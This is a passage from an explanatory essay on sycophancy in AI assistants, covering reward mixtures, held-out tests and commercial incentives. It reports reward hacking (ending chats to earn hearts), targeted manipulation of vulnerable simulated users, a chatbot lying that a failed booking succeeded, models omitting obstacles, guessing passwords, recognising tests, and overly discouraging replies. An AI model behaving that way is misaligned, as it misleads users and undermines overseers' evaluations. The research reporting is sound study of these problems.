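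|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Training raised the reaction rate by 28%, from only about 10 hearts per 10,000 answers to about 13. But helpfulness, as scored by the helpfulness reward model, fell by about 16%. The answers also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks.

The rise in "bye" is reward hacking. Users often give a heart as they leave, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The model with the highest weight learned to end conversations for no reason and sometimes said goodbye several turns in a row. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

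Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, but one of their findings is directly relevant. The love reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so they considered it useful only for tone, and any pressure toward accuracy had to come from the other signals. Each of the three reward models had its own set of prompts, and the weights balanced one training task against another. The researchers didn't describe any step in which a warm answer to a personal question lost points for being unhelpful. They suggest counting the love score only when the helpfulness score is high, as in the last row of the made-up example, but did not test this.

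Meta's later work was more cautious about user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but concluded that these predictions were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asked a clarifying question and give it for the final answer, so the model learned to favour long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues connect this to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. In the end, they used the predictions only to help choose which sample answers the model should imitate.

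A reward model based on users' conversations rated the team's twelfth version higher than the previous one 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. A second reward model, based on internal test conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models, or a win rate above 65%, as a sign that training has gone too far.

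But these safeguards protect engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators who ranked answers by how engaging they were, and the team counted the twelfth version as a failure because people used it less. A developer could follow the same procedure carefully and still produce a model that is very engaging and flatters its users.

### When a lower weight changes little

Developers can adjust the weights in a sum of rewards, but this doesn't always change the model's priorities. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response under a length limit. Brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics, and the models earned nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 training steps, while correctness dropped at first.

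The researchers then tried to prioritize correctness by reducing the weight on length. On a hard competition test, cutting that weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model's behavior clearly changed only at 0.25.

Agreement may be an easy reward in the same way, because an assistant only has to recognize what a user thinks to agree with them, but has to know the answer to correct them. If so, a developer who halves the weight on approval could see little change in sycophancy and wrongly conclude that approval wasn't the cause. This extrapolates from mathematics, though, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment with user approval.

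Making the easier reward conditional worked better. When a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct, accuracy on the same test rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with the researchers' own training method, but the share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight also had more predictable effects with the condition in place.

Liu and colleagues found a further problem in GRPO, a widely used training method. In GRPO, the model generates a group of answers to each request, and each answer's rewards are added up before the totals are rescaled within the group. Suppose there are two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, one for accuracy and one for approval. If one answer earns neither reward, training reinforces the other equally whether it earns one reward or both. An answer that is accurate and well liked then has no advantage over one that is only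 well liked. Rescaling each reward separately before adding them restores the difference. Even if a developer chooses sensible weights, rescaling the totals can therefore remove part of their effect.

### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Ensembles are supposed to deal with errors in the reward models themselves. If five models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them will get ordinary scores from the other four. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported an encouraging early result, using a setup in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human raters and smaller models learn from its choices. But this setup treats the gold model's preferences as correct by definition. If human raters like flattery, every model in an ensemble trained on their choices will learn to reward it, and averaging the models' scores won't remove that bias.

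In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five reward models trained on human preferences, using them to train models that summarize text or answer requests. In some ensembles, the reward models shared their initial training on general text and differed only in their later training on preferences, while in others the initial training differed too.

More varied ensembles did better. In one test, the researchers used each kind of reward to pick the best of many summaries, then had a larger reward model compare the picks with the starting model's summaries. Summaries picked by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average, those picked by an ensemble with shared initial training won 87.3%, and those picked by the more varied ensemble won 90%. The method of combining scores mattered less. Averaging usually did about as well as any other method,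 and taking the minimum generally did worse.

However, no ensemble prevented errors that all its members shared. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training, about 50% of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when training rewarded quality. When it rewarded factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong. An assistant strongly rewarded for avoiding false statements might similarly learn to say very little about the user's mistake.

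These were small models by current standards, but later work hasn't found a much better way of combining reward models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that several methods performed similarly over repeated rounds of training, though larger reward models gained more from being combined. The largest it tested had only 160 million parameters.

Siding with the user appears to be one of the shared errors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, and counted how often a model that had been right switched to the user's suggestion. All five switched on all four question sets, at rates from 12% to 87%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the rates were 22%, 24%, 35%, 50% and 55%.

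By a rough calculation, a majority vote of the five models would agree with the user on about 26% of the MMLU questions if the models made their mistakes independently. That is worse than using the best model alone. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, because the same sentence from the user prompts them all.

Repairing each member first might be better, but it isn't reliable yet. When the researchers tried to remove the bias from the models' internal activity, one model's rate fell from about 37% to 16% on one set of questions, but another's rose from about 76% to 89% on a set of mathematics problems.

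### Manipulation aimed at a few users

A mixture that works for the average user can still fail a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users asked a therapy chatbot about urges such as drug use. Only 2% were "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging the urge. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

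The researchers tried adding standard safety data to the training, but even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting. The safety data didn't include the users the model had learned to exploit, so the model could behave safely in those conversations and still exploit these users. The data did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which made the harm harder to notice.

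Their other safeguard was a second AI model that discarded harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this judge, which often helped, but none was clearly the best. In one setting, a chatbot whose booking tool had failed originally learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. With the judge in place, it stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. A developer who bases an agreement penalty on a faulty detector encourages the same evasion.

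The experiments had no real users, and current models and training methods are quite different from those tested. Still, the reason for the failure doesn't depend on model size. Thumbs-up data comes from the person the assistant is talking to, so the assistant can learn what wins approval from different kinds of people. It usually knows nothing about a hired rater, so it can learn only what wins approval from raters in general.

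### When a mixture helps

Mixing works best when the signals are wrong in different ways. The comparison of three collections of human preference data in *From Preference Data to Personalization* shows that this is possible. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers from competing models, voters more often preferred the more validating answer, by a margin of 8.6 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which collected choices from annotators in five countries to study differences in values, the margin was only 1.5 points. The gap between the two was much larger for mistaken claims about morals and relationships. Chatbot Arena's voters favored validation by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it, by 2.3 points.

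Adding the second collection to the first would weaken the pull toward agreement where it does the most damage. But an equal mix would probably still favor validation, because the second collection's preference for correction is much smaller than the first's preference for agreement. The developer would have to give the first collection much less weight, or leave out the kinds of conversation in which its voters reward the wrong thing. Both options require first breaking the data down by topic and by whether the user was right.

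Tracking each signal separately also helps, because a blended score can rise while one of its parts falls, as helpfulness did in Meta's experiment with hearts. Meta's character team caught its overtrained version partly because two reward models gave it conflicting scores. OpenAI's A/B tests measured approval in several ways, including clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, but all of these can favor a flattering model.

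Medicare's payment formula for hospitals is also a weighted sum, but it is better designed than many blended rewards in AI training because most of the score comes from measures other than patients' answers. A hospital can't lower its infection rate by pleasing patients. The survey's weight is also public, and no hospital can change it by adding a new bonus scheme. But points are interchangeable, so a hospital with mediocre safety results can partly make up for them by pleasing its patients. An AI developer can prevent this kind of substitution in the next round of training by making approval count only for accurate answers. To match the independence of infection rates, it also needs at least one signal that doesn't depend on how much anyone liked the answer.

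## Factuality checks and sycophancy tests kept outside training

Factuality checks count an assistant's false statements, and sycophancy tests count how often it gives in to a mistaken user. Neither measure depends on whether anyone liked the answer, and both stay informative for longer if developers never train on them.

### How a held-out check wears out

A grader may mistake a confident tone for accuracy, in which case training on its scores will make the model sound more confident. Keeping the scores out of training doesn't correct the grader's mistake, but it removes this pressure on the model's answers.

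A test kept outside training is useful only if it affects decisions, but each decision based on it favors models that score well on it. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of an assistant and releases the one that does best on a sycophancy test. This is best-of-$N$ selection applied to whole models instead of single answers. If all ten are equally sycophantic and chance typically shifts each score by about 2 points, the winner will look about 3 points better than it is. With 100 versions, the gap will be about 5 points. The developer can correct for this by giving the winner a second test that played no part in the choice.

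Selection also favors versions whose flattery the grader misses, and a second test with the same grader won't reveal that. But this happens much more slowly than it would if the model were trained on the score. Choosing one of 16 versions uses at most four yes-or-no answers' worth of information, while training uses the score for every answer the model writes.

Other leaks are harder to see. Developers may write new training examples after looking at a model's failures, or use the same grader for training and testing. So the separation between training and testing is a matter of degree, and companies have begun to disclose its extent. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that two of its security tests came from the same data as the training examples, and therefore don't show how the model handles new attacks. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),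 half the prompts in each of several security tests for that later OpenAI model came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. Anthropic writes in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that its alignment tests share no prompts, tooling or detailed scenario designs with training, except where noted.

Hospitals have the same problem. Patient ratings and infection rates both affect Medicare payment, so neither is a held-out check. A hospital would need a measure that doesn't affect anyone's pay, such as a private review of a sample of prescriptions. If it then used the review to decide whose contract to renew, the review would start to become less reliable too.

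Developers can replace a test that is no longer useful within months, but replacing tests makes it harder to track progress. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards generally aren't comparable with its latest ones, because its policies, graders and test sets keep changing. HCAHPS changes slowly enough to mostly avoid this problem.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

For long answers to public test prompts, OpenAI checked GPT-5 with an earlier model, o3, in three steps:

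1. One copy of o3 lists every factual claim in the answer that is relevant to the prompt.
2. Other copies receive the claims in batches of ten, search the web and mark each claim true, false or unsure.
3. The number of false claims, divided by the total number of claims, gives the error rate.

An answer might claim that viruses cause colds, antibiotics kill bacteria, most colds pass within ten days, and zinc cures colds. Only the last of these four claims is false, so the error rate is 25%. If the assistant adds four easy facts about colds, the rate falls to 12.5%, although the bad advice is still there. Counting the answers that contain at least one major error avoids this problem.

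OpenAI also checked answers to prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and reported both measures.

| Measure | GPT-5 main model, compared with GPT-4o | GPT-5 thinking model, compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims with an error | 26% lower | 65% lower |
| Answers with at least one major error | 44% fewer | 78% fewer |

AIgazine reports absolute error rates from a later OpenAI system card. GPT-5's thinking model got about 1.1% of claims wrong, GPT-5.1's got 1.5% and GPT-5.2's 0.8%. The share of answers with at least one major error rose from 7.3% to 8.8%, then fell to 5.8%.

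To validate the grader, OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Still, a 25% disagreement rate is high when the models get only about 1% of claims wrong, unless the people were judging unusually hard claims.

Comparisons between models can be useful even when the grader is fairly poor. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 5% of true claims and misses 20% of false ones. If an old model gets 10% of its claims wrong and a new one 5%, the grader will report error rates of 12.5% and about 8.8%. The true error rate has halved, but the reported rate has fallen by only 30%. Grading mistakes that affect both models equally therefore tend to understate progress. It is more worrying if the grader misses more of the new model's false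 claims, perhaps because they sound more plausible. In OpenAI's test, both the assistant and the grader could search the web, so the assistant could repeat a falsehood found on many websites and the grader could accept it.

### Flattery without a false claim

A factuality check can only test statements that are true or false, and much flattery contains no such statements. Suppose a user plans to put their savings into a café, and the assistant gives correct information about rents and licenses but also calls the plan brave. Every factual claim passes the check, but a web search cannot establish whether the plan deserves that praise.

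Factuality checks can also miss sycophancy about feelings and taste. If a user is sure that a friend's late reply was an insult, the assistant can say that anyone would feel hurt without suggesting that the friend may have been busy. If a user shares a dull poem, the assistant can call it moving. The checks also start from what the answer says, so they can't detect a missing correction or warning.

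An update to GPT-5 in October 2025 shows that factuality and other aspects of good advice can change independently. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. On a new test of whether the model avoids encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence, the share of acceptable answers rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, the share of hallucinated answers rose from 49% to 52%. The increase in hallucinations is small and may be chance, but a factuality check would not have detected the improvement on emotional dependence.

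The size of the first change may also be misleading, because OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly. The old model was therefore bound to do poorly on it.

### Tests that tempt a model to agree

Sycophancy tests put a model in a situation where agreeing would be wrong, and count how often it agrees anyway.

In the simplest version, the tester puts a false premise in the question, such as asking which antibiotic works fastest on a cold. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, gives results for one such test. Claude Mythos Preview rejected the false premise 80% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 76% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 about 57%. Some of the failures may be due to gaps in the models' knowledge rather than approval-seeking.

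The MASK test separates the two. It establishes what the model believes, then puts pressure on it through the user's message or the system prompt, and counts how often the model contradicts its own belief. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on this test than other recent Claude models. For example, it would write that the moon landing was fake when a system prompt steered it to. Its reasoning showed that it recognized the claim as false but considered the request low-harm. This is closer to obeying an employer than to flattering a user, but the user still gets a false answer.

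In pushback tests, the model gives a correct answer and the user objects without evidence. A tester should also object to some wrong answers, because otherwise the test rewards models that never change their answers. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right at first. One never changes an answer, so it ends with 80 right. The other abandons 10 correct answers but fixes 15 of its 20 mistakes, so it ends with 85. The usual sycophancy score would still rank the first model higher, because it never gave up a correct answer.

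Short tests can't show what happens when someone talks to an assistant for hours, so developers use models to simulate the user. In Anthropic's automated audit, an investigator model plays the user, can write the system prompt and invent the results of tools, and can rewind a conversation to try another approach. Anthropic ran about 4,100 such sessions on Mythos 5.1, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. A separate judge model scored each session on several dozen kinds of behavior, including sycophancy (which Anthropic defines here as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition) and encouraging a user's delusions.

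Anthropic has also released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), its scores run from 1 (best) to 10 and combine how often a fault occurs with how severe it is.

These averages can make large changes look small. The judge scores nearly every session for sycophancy, including sessions about weapons or sabotage, where flattery is unlikely. If flattery were possible in 5% of sessions, a model that scored 6 in those and 1 everywhere else would average 1.25. A successor that scored 3.5 in those sessions and 1 everywhere else would average about 1.13. Anthropic acknowledges that the absolute scores are often hard to interpret and are useful mainly for comparing models.

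The judge may also share the faults it is looking for. In this audit, the judge was Claude Mythos 5, an older model related to the one it was judging. Anthropic tests whether its models grade a transcript more leniently when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos 5.1 showed a small bias of about 0.1 points out of 10, and Mythos 5 showed no clear sign of one. But the test can't detect faults that a judge misses no matter who it thinks wrote the transcript. If Claude models generally mistake a deferential tone for ordinary politeness, a Claude judge will probably do the same.

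OpenAI also uses simulated users in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It grades every reply instead of only the last one, because a model may respond well at first and worse later.

### What recent models score

The developers' own tests suggest that sycophancy has continued to fall. Anthropic reports a marked improvement from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5, and in a later audit it found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic overall than earlier models. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had the best overall audit results of any model so far.

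An overall result like this gives little information about flattery, because the audit covers dozens of behaviors. The announcement emphasizes that Opus 5.5 is less likely to take actions that are hard to reverse or that exceed its instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model's results on tests of user wellbeing, bias and related matters as broadly comparable to those of its predecessor, Opus 5. OpenAI's headline alignment results for GPT-6 Astra likewise concern security boundaries and staying within an authorized task. Developers have good reason to test for these faults as models do more work on their own, but a model that respects every boundary can still flatter its user by calling a bad plan excellent.

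OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the company's newest models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This is a failure of candor rather than flattery, because it makes the work look better to the user than it was.

Few companies' models appear side by side on the same sycophancy test. In a comparison Anthropic published in April 2026, its Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and noticeably better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. But Anthropic's expert testers reported that Opus 4.7 was prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". A model can have a good average score over thousands of varied scenarios and still show a specific weakness when people test for it.

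Less sycophancy has sometimes come with a colder manner. Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, Anthropic's term for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Mythos 5.1 also did worse than Mythos 5 on this measure and on warmth. A developer who tracked only sycophancy would count both models as improvements. Users who wanted encouragement with a sound plan might reasonably disagree, because needless discouragement is also bad advice.

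### When a model recognizes the test

These scores reflect ordinary use only if a model behaves the same way when it is being tested. Hospital staff can tell when an inspector is on the ward, and AI models are getting better at recognizing tests.

Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, although the effects on its behavior have so far been modest. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated, according to OpenAI's system card as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

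A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one long simulated conversation, a user sought emotional support, and neither the prompts nor the model's replies mentioned grading, but the tool's descriptions represented the conversation as a graded evaluation. Natural behavior matters most to a sycophancy test in conversations like this. In other transcripts, the tool found signs that the model considered a caveat important but left it out, which a judge who sees only the answer could easily miss. The transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model, and Anthropic selected them because its monitoring had flagged them, so they don't show how common either problem is.

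Claude Mythos 5.2 appears to recognize tests more often than its predecessors. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects the figures. A judge model rated each audit transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

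As cheema points out, these percentages don't measure how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 apparently considered a situation fake and then took an action it should have refused, so recognizing a test can make a model's score too low as well as too high.

To measure how test awareness affects sycophancy, a developer could suppress the model's internal activity associated with being tested, rerun the same sycophancy test and compare the results. If flattery rises, the original score was too favorable. Anthropic included sycophancy tests in an experiment of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6.

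Developers can also build the test from real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write a new final reply. It used this method to estimate rates of forbidden content and deception, but the same approach would work for flattery. Because real people wrote the messages, the model has few signs that it is being tested. However, replacing only the last reply can't show whether the new model would have taken the earlier conversation in a better or worse direction. The grader also has to work out whether the user was right, which the writer of an artificial test already knows.

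### What carries over from training

A good score on a held-out test matters because users will bring problems that no one tested. Training against sycophancy helps with those problems only if its effects extend beyond the training examples.

GPT-5's training against deception offers some evidence. OpenAI gave the thinking model impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The tasks included programming with an obstacle it couldn't get past, web searches with broken tools and questions about missing images. OpenAI then tested the model in similar situations and on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline to answer because they are unanswerable or rest on poor information.

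| Test | Failures by o3 | Failures by GPT-5's thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| Programming with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Broken search tools | 61% | 11% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks, and failures on them fell by about 64% to 90%. On AbstentionBench, where a failure means answering a question the model should have declined, failures fell by only about 16%. This difference would be expected if much of the improvement was limited to situations like those the model had trained on. However, AbstentionBench may also be harder, and GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways.

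*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from experiments on older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in a test of misbehavior improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. A developer who had looked only at the test would have concluded that the training worked. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

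A model can apply an unwanted lesson beyond the tasks that taught it. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that a few computer tasks began at a login screen without supplying a password, and that training was rewarding the model for guessing one. Anthropic built a test from tasks that hadn't had this fault in training. Mythos 5.1 and all the other production models in the comparison tried to guess passwords every time. Anthropic removed the affected tasks only from later training runs, too late to correct Mythos 5.1.

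Training that seems unrelated to facts can also affect accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to write warmer answers. The warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on tasks such as answering medical questions and rejecting conspiracy theories. The warm models were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness. Training the same models to be colder did not have this effect, so the cause was probably the warmth rather than the extra training.

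The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of ability, so a developer who ran only those tests after changing an assistant's tone would have missed the damage. Finding it requires a test in which an unhappy user is wrong about something, such as a person miserable with a cold who is sure that only antibiotics will help.

Despite these results, a developer may not have to train separately for every situation. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehavior fell to about zero in a test where it had to act in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

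The likely explanation is that this material teaches reasons along with behavior. A model trained only to contradict false claims about antibiotics has little to guide its response to a dull poem, but one that has learned why people need candid advice could apply that reason in both cases. However, the experiments concerned ethical behavior in general. A comparable study of flattery would have to measure undeserved praise, softened feedback and omitted warnings after training on none of them.

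## Commercial pressure to keep assistants agreeable

A developer who knows how to train a candid assistant also needs a reason to sell one. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market provides that reason, because people in their experiments preferred an assistant that took their side. Later experiments suggest that this preference has limits, and its effect on a company depends on who pays for the assistant and what they pay for.

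### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done or plan to do. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. One set of test messages contained about 3,000 ordinary requests for advice, each paired with a reply from a person. Another contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong. The models sided with them 51% of the time. They also endorsed many harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

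The study's best-known result is that AI models affirm users' actions "49% more often than humans". This wording understates the gap. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of replies to ordinary requests for advice, so a rate 49% higher would be about 58%. In an earlier version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, the rates for individual models ranged from 77% to 94%, averaging about 87%. That average is more than twice the human rate and about 48 percentage points above it. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* correctly describes the study's chart in percentage points, with individual models 38 to 55 points above people.

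However, these rates exclude most of the models' answers to the ordinary requests. Depending on the model, 57% to 86% of those answers were neutral or endorsed the user only by implication, and the researchers left them out because human annotators couldn't reliably tell the two kinds apart. When all answers are included, people explicitly endorsed the user in about 12% of replies, GPT-4o in 19% and GPT-5 in 39%. Two small open models did so about as often as people or less often.

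The order of the two OpenAI models is reversed for statements about harmful actions. GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the action in about 15% of all its answers, and GPT-5 did so in about 4%. A developer can therefore make a model more careful about harmful plans while it still readily sides with users on everyday matters.

### Whether people prefer it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. About two thirds imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a single response to it. The other 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Among these 800, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends, than those who talked to the non-sycophantic one.

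Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they were also 13% more willing to use the sycophantic chatbot again, and trusted its competence and integrity somewhat more.

But the alternative assistant in the live conversations was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. It would have blamed even someone who had behaved well, so some participants may have disliked its unfairness more than its honesty. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and report that people often took neutral responses as agreement.

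In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they would most want to continue talking to. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected from an even split.

People who chose the agreeable chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was objective. So people who have tried both kinds can have different reasons for wanting to return, which a company can't tell apart if it only counts return visits. A large minority, about 45%, preferred one of the other chatbots.

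In Naveed and Fain's study, which is closer to everyday use, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day workweek, and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Each person used one of four versions of the same OpenAI model. Naveed and Fain also tested these versions against a simulated user who repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The version instructed to put accuracy first was still right 82% of the time, the default version 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%.

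The participants' ratings hardly reflected these differences. The accurate version was the least satisfying, and the most sycophantic one did about as well as the default despite being unreliable, probably because few users had any occasion to discover this. Their finished emails were about equally good whichever version they had used. With only about 50 people per version in each study, a modest difference in ratings could have gone undetected.

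### When more flattery stops paying

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested a much wider range of choices. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each, drawn from 30 that economists use to study decisions. In one, participants decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, such as toward sending a little or a lot. They then decided either alone or after a few minutes with a chatbot, which had either ordinary instructions or instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning.

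The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised, on average, supported the way the person was already leaning. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who decided alone. Someone who leans toward sending a lot of money has probably thought less about the reasons for keeping it, so the few opposing points the chatbot raises can matter more than the many supporting ones. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people's errors slightly smaller.

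Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of this benefit. When 77% of the considerations it gave supported the user, people with opposite leanings ended up about as far apart as if they had never consulted it. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people further apart.

These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues'. In the earlier experiments, people who had talked to a flattering chatbot felt more in the right than people who had talked to a disapproving one, but that comparison doesn't establish whether the flattered group felt more in the right than before the conversation. The subject also matters, because people have much more pride invested in a quarrel with their sister than in a sales forecast. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may do more harm when a decision concerns someone's identity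 or self-image.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task, knowing that their choice might determine which one they got.

| Change in the chatbot | Usefulness (1 to 5) | Enjoyment (1 to 5) | Wanted the same chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sycophantic instructions | −0.07 | −0.03 | −1.5 percentage points |
| GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o | +0.18 | +0.12 | +5.3 percentage points |

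Extra flattery carried a tiny penalty, and switching from the older model to the newer one had a larger effect. On tasks like these, a company that wants users to return should improve its model's competence rather than change how much it flatters. Participants were more eager to consult a chatbot on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less eager on moral ones.

To check what companies currently sell, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations. About 65% were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less one-sided than the more sycophantic version. One-sidedness showed no clear upward trend from 2024 onward. This is useful evidence against the idea that companies are competing to make their assistants ever more flattering. However,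 the test covered only first replies to messages about economic decisions, so it would not detect whether a company had made its assistant more flattering in long personal conversations.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already provide about as much validation as users want. They didn't test a chatbot that was less sycophantic than usual, but Naveed and Fain did, and users liked it less. Together, the two studies suggest that approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of today's assistants, then stops rising. If so, competition won't make assistants more and more flattering, but it will penalize any company that makes its assistant much more candid than the others.

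### Flattery that users notice

Users complain about flattery when they notice it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written in the second half of 2025. Answers that opened with praise for the question annoyed many people. Some tested ChatGPT by proposing business ideas they knew to be bad, or by posing as a different person in the same situation. Others compared its answers with those of Claude or Gemini, or wrote instructions telling it to be more critical.

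Noshin and colleagues classified about 9% of the discussion as expressing serious concern about sycophancy. This isn't an estimate of the share of all users who are concerned, because the researchers collected the posts by searching for words related to flattery, and people who post on such a forum are probably more attentive than most. Some users of the same forum wanted affirmation, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, and some of them said it really helped.

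These complaints put pressure on companies to remove the flattery that people recognize. An opening compliment is easier to spot than an answer that leaves out the other person's side of a quarrel. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations and written scenarios, about 7% of the people who got sycophantic answers described the AI as objective or unbiased in their written comments, compared with 8% of those who got the opposite. A company that responds only to complaints could therefore drop the compliments and keep the one-sided advice. Its users would be happier but less likely to notice that the assistant was still flattering them.

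User complaints can also lead developers to make assistants more flattering. The Decoder reports that, according to former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin, developers deliberately trained a model to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to its honest assessments of their personalities. This is one person's recollection, but it is plausible that developers would add flattery as the quickest way to stop upsetting users, without wanting to mislead them.

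### OpenAI between its users and its own rules

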